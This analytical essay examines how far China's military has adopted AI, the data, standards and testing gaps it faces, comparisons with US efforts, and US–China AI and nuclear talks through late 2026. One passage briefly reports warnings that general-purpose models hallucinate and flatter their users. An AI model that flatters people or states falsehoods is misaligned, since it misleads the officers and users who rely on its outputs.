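The best public evidence that units are using such systems comes from *PLA Daily*, which has an incentive to report success. *数据订单：为战斗力建设重新“配方”* (Sun and Cheng, July 2026) describes a data team in the Information Support Force, which the PLA created in 2024 to run its networks. An engineer recalled a joint exercise in which the network was down, so the data a drone had collected reached the command post only after the drone landed and someone removed its memory card. By then the opportunity had passed. He said drones now send their data during the flight. His account supports the earlier complaint that much information never left the platform that collected it, and suggests that the PLA has made progress.

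A week later Zhu and Gao (2026), in *从“吵”到“静”，“中军帐”内景象之变在于数据赋能信息制胜*, described a command post where software gathers information from previously separate sources and sends each officer what the job requires. In one simulated exercise, the system detected that an enemy firing position had moved and alerted the officers concerned. A commander told the newspaper that the time between finding a target and striking it is now much shorter, but the article gives no figures.

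*PLA Daily*'s *“专属数据池”涵蓄智胜动能* (2026) reported a demonstration in which units responded to simulated targets according to their positions and weapons. It compared the process to food delivery. In a January 2025 article in the same newspaper, officers of an air defense brigade had proposed a similar way of assigning targets.

These reports go beyond the conceptual discussion that Wang and colleagues found up to mid-2025. But they describe exercises and demonstrations, and much of the improvement they report comes from better networks and shared data, which the PLA would call informatization.

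Outside observers are less impressed. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) relied partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan and other places who have dealt with the PLA directly. They think the PLA could have serious trouble in wartime with targets it has not planned for. Handling such targets is the task that the command post in the July article supposedly does faster. Both accounts could be right, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses while *PLA Daily* looks for achievements, and because a system that works well in an exercise may fail when an enemy jams it.

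### Which obstacles remain

General-purpose models have made the complaint that AI was too narrow out of date. In the DeepSeek request of August 2025, one model is expected to do half a dozen different jobs. Trust is still a problem with these more capable models, as the warnings about hallucination and flattery show.

General-purpose models reduce the shortage of data but do not end it. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defense. A strong model can write or label training examples that would otherwise take people months, but it can't supply enemy submarine recordings that it has never received. The journal articles in RAND's review still describe gaps in underwater and air combat data, and propose more collection, simulated data and methods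 that need fewer examples. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers complaining that reconnaissance data arrive unlabeled and mixed with enemy deception. The PLA has been spending money on the more manageable part of the problem, including a $5.1 million contract with a state-owned institute in Nanjing for a system to gather and use large amounts of data.

**Standards.** There is little newer evidence. Researchers in RAND's review propose common measurement methods and a platform for sharing equipment test data, which suggests that the PLA still lacked them or had not adopted them widely. Sun and Cheng mention a duty office whose staff were tired of switching between several screens and asked the data team to put troop deployments, weather and flood warnings on one. This small example is consistent with systems that still did not work together. Neither procurement study shows whether the PLA has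 set the common standards for algorithms and interfaces that the earlier authors wanted.

**Testing.** The PLA is working on testing and evaluation, but the public evidence includes no results. A drone manufacturer won a contract to develop measures of how well the sensors on its Rainbow-4 drone perform, and the PLA Army Research Institute has published a framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of AI systems. Deadlines of three to six months may be long enough to reject a bad prototype, but they leave little time for the extensive trials that the earlier authors recommended. Falsified evaluation reports and training certificates, which Jones and colleagues list among the effects of corruption in the PLA, are a more serious problem. Such records could also end up in the data that train AI systems.

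The evidence of actual use is strongest in training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) reports from a Rocket Force brigade that added AI to its simulator because soldiers said the old one felt like a video game. The new system sets real troops against a simulated enemy designed to outwit them. It also records which crews react slowly. Instructors used to score crews partly by impression. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes similar automatic assessments for fighter pilots. Software that scores crews from their recorded actions is probably harder to cheat than a form that an officer fills in. Neither article covers whether crews trained this way do better against a live opponent.

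## What the evidence means for the military comparison and for talks

### Who is ahead

Some Americans have said that China already leads in military AI. The Pentagon's former software chief told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that the United States had lost the contest, and in 2023 technology executives warned that it was falling behind. Others have said that China trails but will field unsafe systems to catch up. Bresnick counters both views by citing Chinese defense experts who believe the United States is ahead and distrust current AI. He calls their belief in an American lead an "inverse anxiety" because experts in each country think the other is winning.

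Chinese and US experts who say their own country is behind cannot both be right about the contest as a whole. It is easy to overestimate a rival, because engineers see their own failures every week but mostly hear about the other side's successes. Several of the Chinese papers cite publicly reported tests of US systems, and militaries seldom publicize tests that go wrong. Alarm about a rival also helps to win budgets in both countries.

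Such anxiety is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experts in a country that is behind say so 90 percent of the time, and experts in a country that is ahead still call it behind 70 percent of the time. Someone who starts by giving each country an even chance of leading should, after hearing the Chinese complaints, raise the chance that China is behind from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. Hearing the American complaints as well would bring it back to 50 percent.

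Bresnick's study can't settle the matter either, because he did not examine a matching set of American writings and judged the American side from public assessments and officials' statements. A real comparison would need to cover how many units have working systems, how often those systems are right when an enemy jams and deceives them, and whether the troops use them. Both countries keep most of this secret.

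The comparison also depends on where the war is fought. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would fight near its own coast and could use many sensors and short communication links on land. American forces would rely more on satellites and on communication links across the Pacific. The PLA's AI could be worse than that of the United States and still be good enough for that war.

The claim that China will field unsafe AI is harder to test. The experts' misgivings are evidence that some people in the Chinese defense world care about the risk, but they do not show that China will hold back unreliable systems. A commander under pressure might field a system that the engineers distrust. Bresnick also notes that the experts who call AI a "double-edged sword" still seem to favor developing it, because success would give the PLA its best chance of winning.

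### American obstacles

The United States also has problems with testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to cut its staff by about half. He said much of its work was redundant. That summer, during a Navy trial off California, an unmanned boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault.

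Adoption has also been slower than the Pentagon promised. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The program had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for officials to remove obstacles to data sharing, along with testing and certification requirements. This suggests that American units still struggle to access one another's data, much as the Chinese authors say PLA units do. Hegseth also judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than fielding imperfect systems, so any fear of Chinese AI on those grounds applies to American AI too.

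This evidence shows that a Chinese obstacle is not automatically an American advantage, though China's lack of combat experience remains the most plausible exception. It does not show that the two militaries are equally capable. The United States publishes far more about its failures than China does, so a long list of American problems may partly reflect openness.

### Bresnick's position in 2024 and 2026

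In 2024 Bresnick wanted to "right-size the threat" from China, and he returned to the subject at the end of the year in his essay *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*.

By 2026 his emphasis had changed. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), which introduces an article he wrote with Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul for *Foreign Affairs*, describes a "rapid push" to bring AI into China's military modernization. He and McFaul also argued for tighter limits on China's access to advanced American chips, citing the PLA's requests for these chips.

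Bresnick's two positions mostly answer different questions. In 2024 he asked how far the PLA had come, and in 2026 he asked how fast it was moving and what the United States should do about it. The positions are compatible because a military can be behind and still be moving quickly. His evidence had also changed, from journal articles to purchase documents. The case for chip controls even depends on China having obstacles, because withholding chips from a country that could easily make its own would achieve little.

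There is still some tension between them. Computing power was a minor complaint in the 59 articles, which dealt much more with data, communications, standards and testing. Chip controls do not directly worsen those problems. If those problems are the main ones holding the PLA back, the controls will slow it less than their supporters hope. The argument for controls is stronger if the PLA now depends on large general-purpose models, which need a great deal of computing power to train and run. The requests for systems based on DeepSeek are some evidence that it does, but they do not show how much of the PLA's fighting power will come from such models.

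### The case for narrow talks

Bresnick draws a second policy conclusion from the experts' worries. The US Defense Department also has doubts about unreliable AI, so he thinks both countries would benefit from discussing the risks. He proposes three subjects:

- **Nuclear command and control.** The two sides could discuss limits on what AI does in the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders.
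- **T&E.** They could discuss standards for military AI systems.
- **Confidence-building measures.** These are modest steps that make a military's behavior easier to read, such as giving notice of an exercise with unmanned aircraft.

He does not expect binding agreements on military AI in the present climate, but he thinks talks could improve understanding and perhaps head off an arms race. Even in a better climate, a binding agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire, and its owner could change that with a software update.

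A 2026 proposal would add decision support systems to the agenda. This is sensible because a promise that humans will make the decision does not cover the software they use to understand the situation. An officer who has two minutes to respond and sees only what the software has selected may have no real control over the decision.

### An unreliable targeting aid

Suppose the PLA has a targeting aid that picks out warships in radar images. On a typical day it examines 200 ships, of which 10 are warships and 190 are civilian. It flags 9 of the warships but also 5 percent of the civilian ships, or 9 to 10 of them, so about half of its alerts are wrong.

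A PLA officer who learns this has good reason to distrust the aid, and so does an American officer whose ships sail nearby. A false alert could lead to an attack on a ferry and then to a crisis. Avoiding this is the shared interest Bresnick has in mind.

But the same doubt may lead the PLA to keep the aid out of service or to require someone to check each alert with a camera. It may also lead the PLA to spend more on improving the aid, which is what the Chinese authors mostly recommend. Fear of unreliable AI therefore does not guarantee restraint, and it could even speed up an arms race if each side hurries to fix its systems before the other does.

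Supporters of talks can reply that talks are useful even to a military that fully intends to deploy the aid later. Improving it may take years, and during that time both countries want to keep a false alert from starting a war. They could agree, for example, that a person will independently confirm a target, or that each side will quickly explain an accident.

Sharing testing methods raises a harder problem. Suppose American specialists explain how to test such an aid in heavy rain and under jamming, and Chinese engineers use the advice to cut its false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. The aid now flags about two civilian ships a day, and more than four-fifths of its alerts are correct. Civilian crews are safer, but the PLA also wastes fewer missiles and can attack real warships, including American ones, with more confidence.

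Accidents might not become rarer. If the PLA trusted the improved aid enough to use it on five times as many ships, the number of false alerts would return to its original level. Some of the safety gain would therefore depend on how commanders used the aid once they trusted it more.

One answer is for the two sides to agree on testing principles without exchanging test data or software. They could agree, for example, that tests should include jamming, unfamiliar weather and the officer who will use the aid. This would give the rival less help, but it would also reduce the benefit, because the Chinese authors already know they should test in varied conditions. They say they lack standards, money and a way to measure performance.

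Talks would do better to begin with systems whose reliability helps both sides. Each country benefits if the other's nuclear warning system stops mistaking harmless events for an attack. A more accurate warning system does little to help its owner strike first, whereas a more accurate targeting aid helps its owner win battles. This is a good reason to put nuclear command ahead of general test and evaluation standards on the agenda, although the two topics overlap because methods for testing one kind of sensor software often work for another.

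Another objection is that China would use talks to learn about American systems. But former US officials argued in July 2026 that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Both sides could learn from talks, and the one that knows less about the other has more to gain. That may well be the United States, since so much of what outsiders know about the PLA's AI comes from journal articles and purchase notices.

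The argument is weakest where it infers the Chinese government's interests from experts' worries. The Chinese experts Bresnick cites may have no influence on the PLA, in which case their fears show only that some Chinese specialists would understand an American proposal. RAND's researchers suggest that the PLA may have a blind spot about escalation. If so, the talks are more necessary, but the PLA might be less willing to hold them.

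Chinese leaders' statements and agreements are therefore the better evidence of official interest. Their statements are easy to make and hard to check, but they come from people who can give the PLA orders.

### The record of talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bresnick thought the meeting exposed tensions but was a step in the right direction. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that military AI should be approached with prudence.

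The statement remains the clearest agreement between the two countries on military AI, and it covers one of Bresnick's three subjects. However, it is not binding and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to launch, so each country can still use AI in the warning and decision support systems that would inform that decision.

Contact resumed under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a Chinese commerce ministry briefing, reported that the first session took place in September during trade consultations in the United States. The setting matters because trade officials do not command forces or write rules for weapons.

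Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua separately listed an agreement that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Its description of the memorandum does not mention AI.

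Reactions to the summit were cautious. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that it had ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

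US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

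Bessent was talking about advanced models in general, but talks about them could still affect weapons because PLA units have asked for command systems built on commercial models. A method for finding faults in a chatbot may also work on a military system based on the same model. The worry about helping a rival therefore also applies to civilian talks, though less directly.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article contains nothing specific about military AI and does not mention a session of the dialogue.

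On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If the dialogue takes place, it would be a natural place to discuss AI in warning and command systems, and could build on the 2024 statement.

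Chip controls have complicated this diplomacy but have not stopped it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described new friction over American restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs to test the improved relationship. Bresnick favors both controls and talks. The events of 2026 suggest that a government can pursue them together, at least for some months, although the talks so far have required little of either side.

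The military memorandum has moved more slowly than the AI dialogue. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements within the US administration were holding up the memorandum. If this secondhand report is accurate, Chinese reluctance is not the only obstacle to talks.

The delay leaves it unclear which channel would handle an attack caused by an AI error. Suppose the targeting aid mistook a ferry for a warship and a PLA missile sank it. The new channel is for AI incidents, but Xinhua's list does not define them, and the channel grew out of talks led by economic officials. The military memorandum is meant for crises between the armed forces, but the officers using it might not know for hours, or might not want to admit, that software had caused the attack. Washington would want to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate,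 but the announced arrangements do not make clear who in Beijing would answer.
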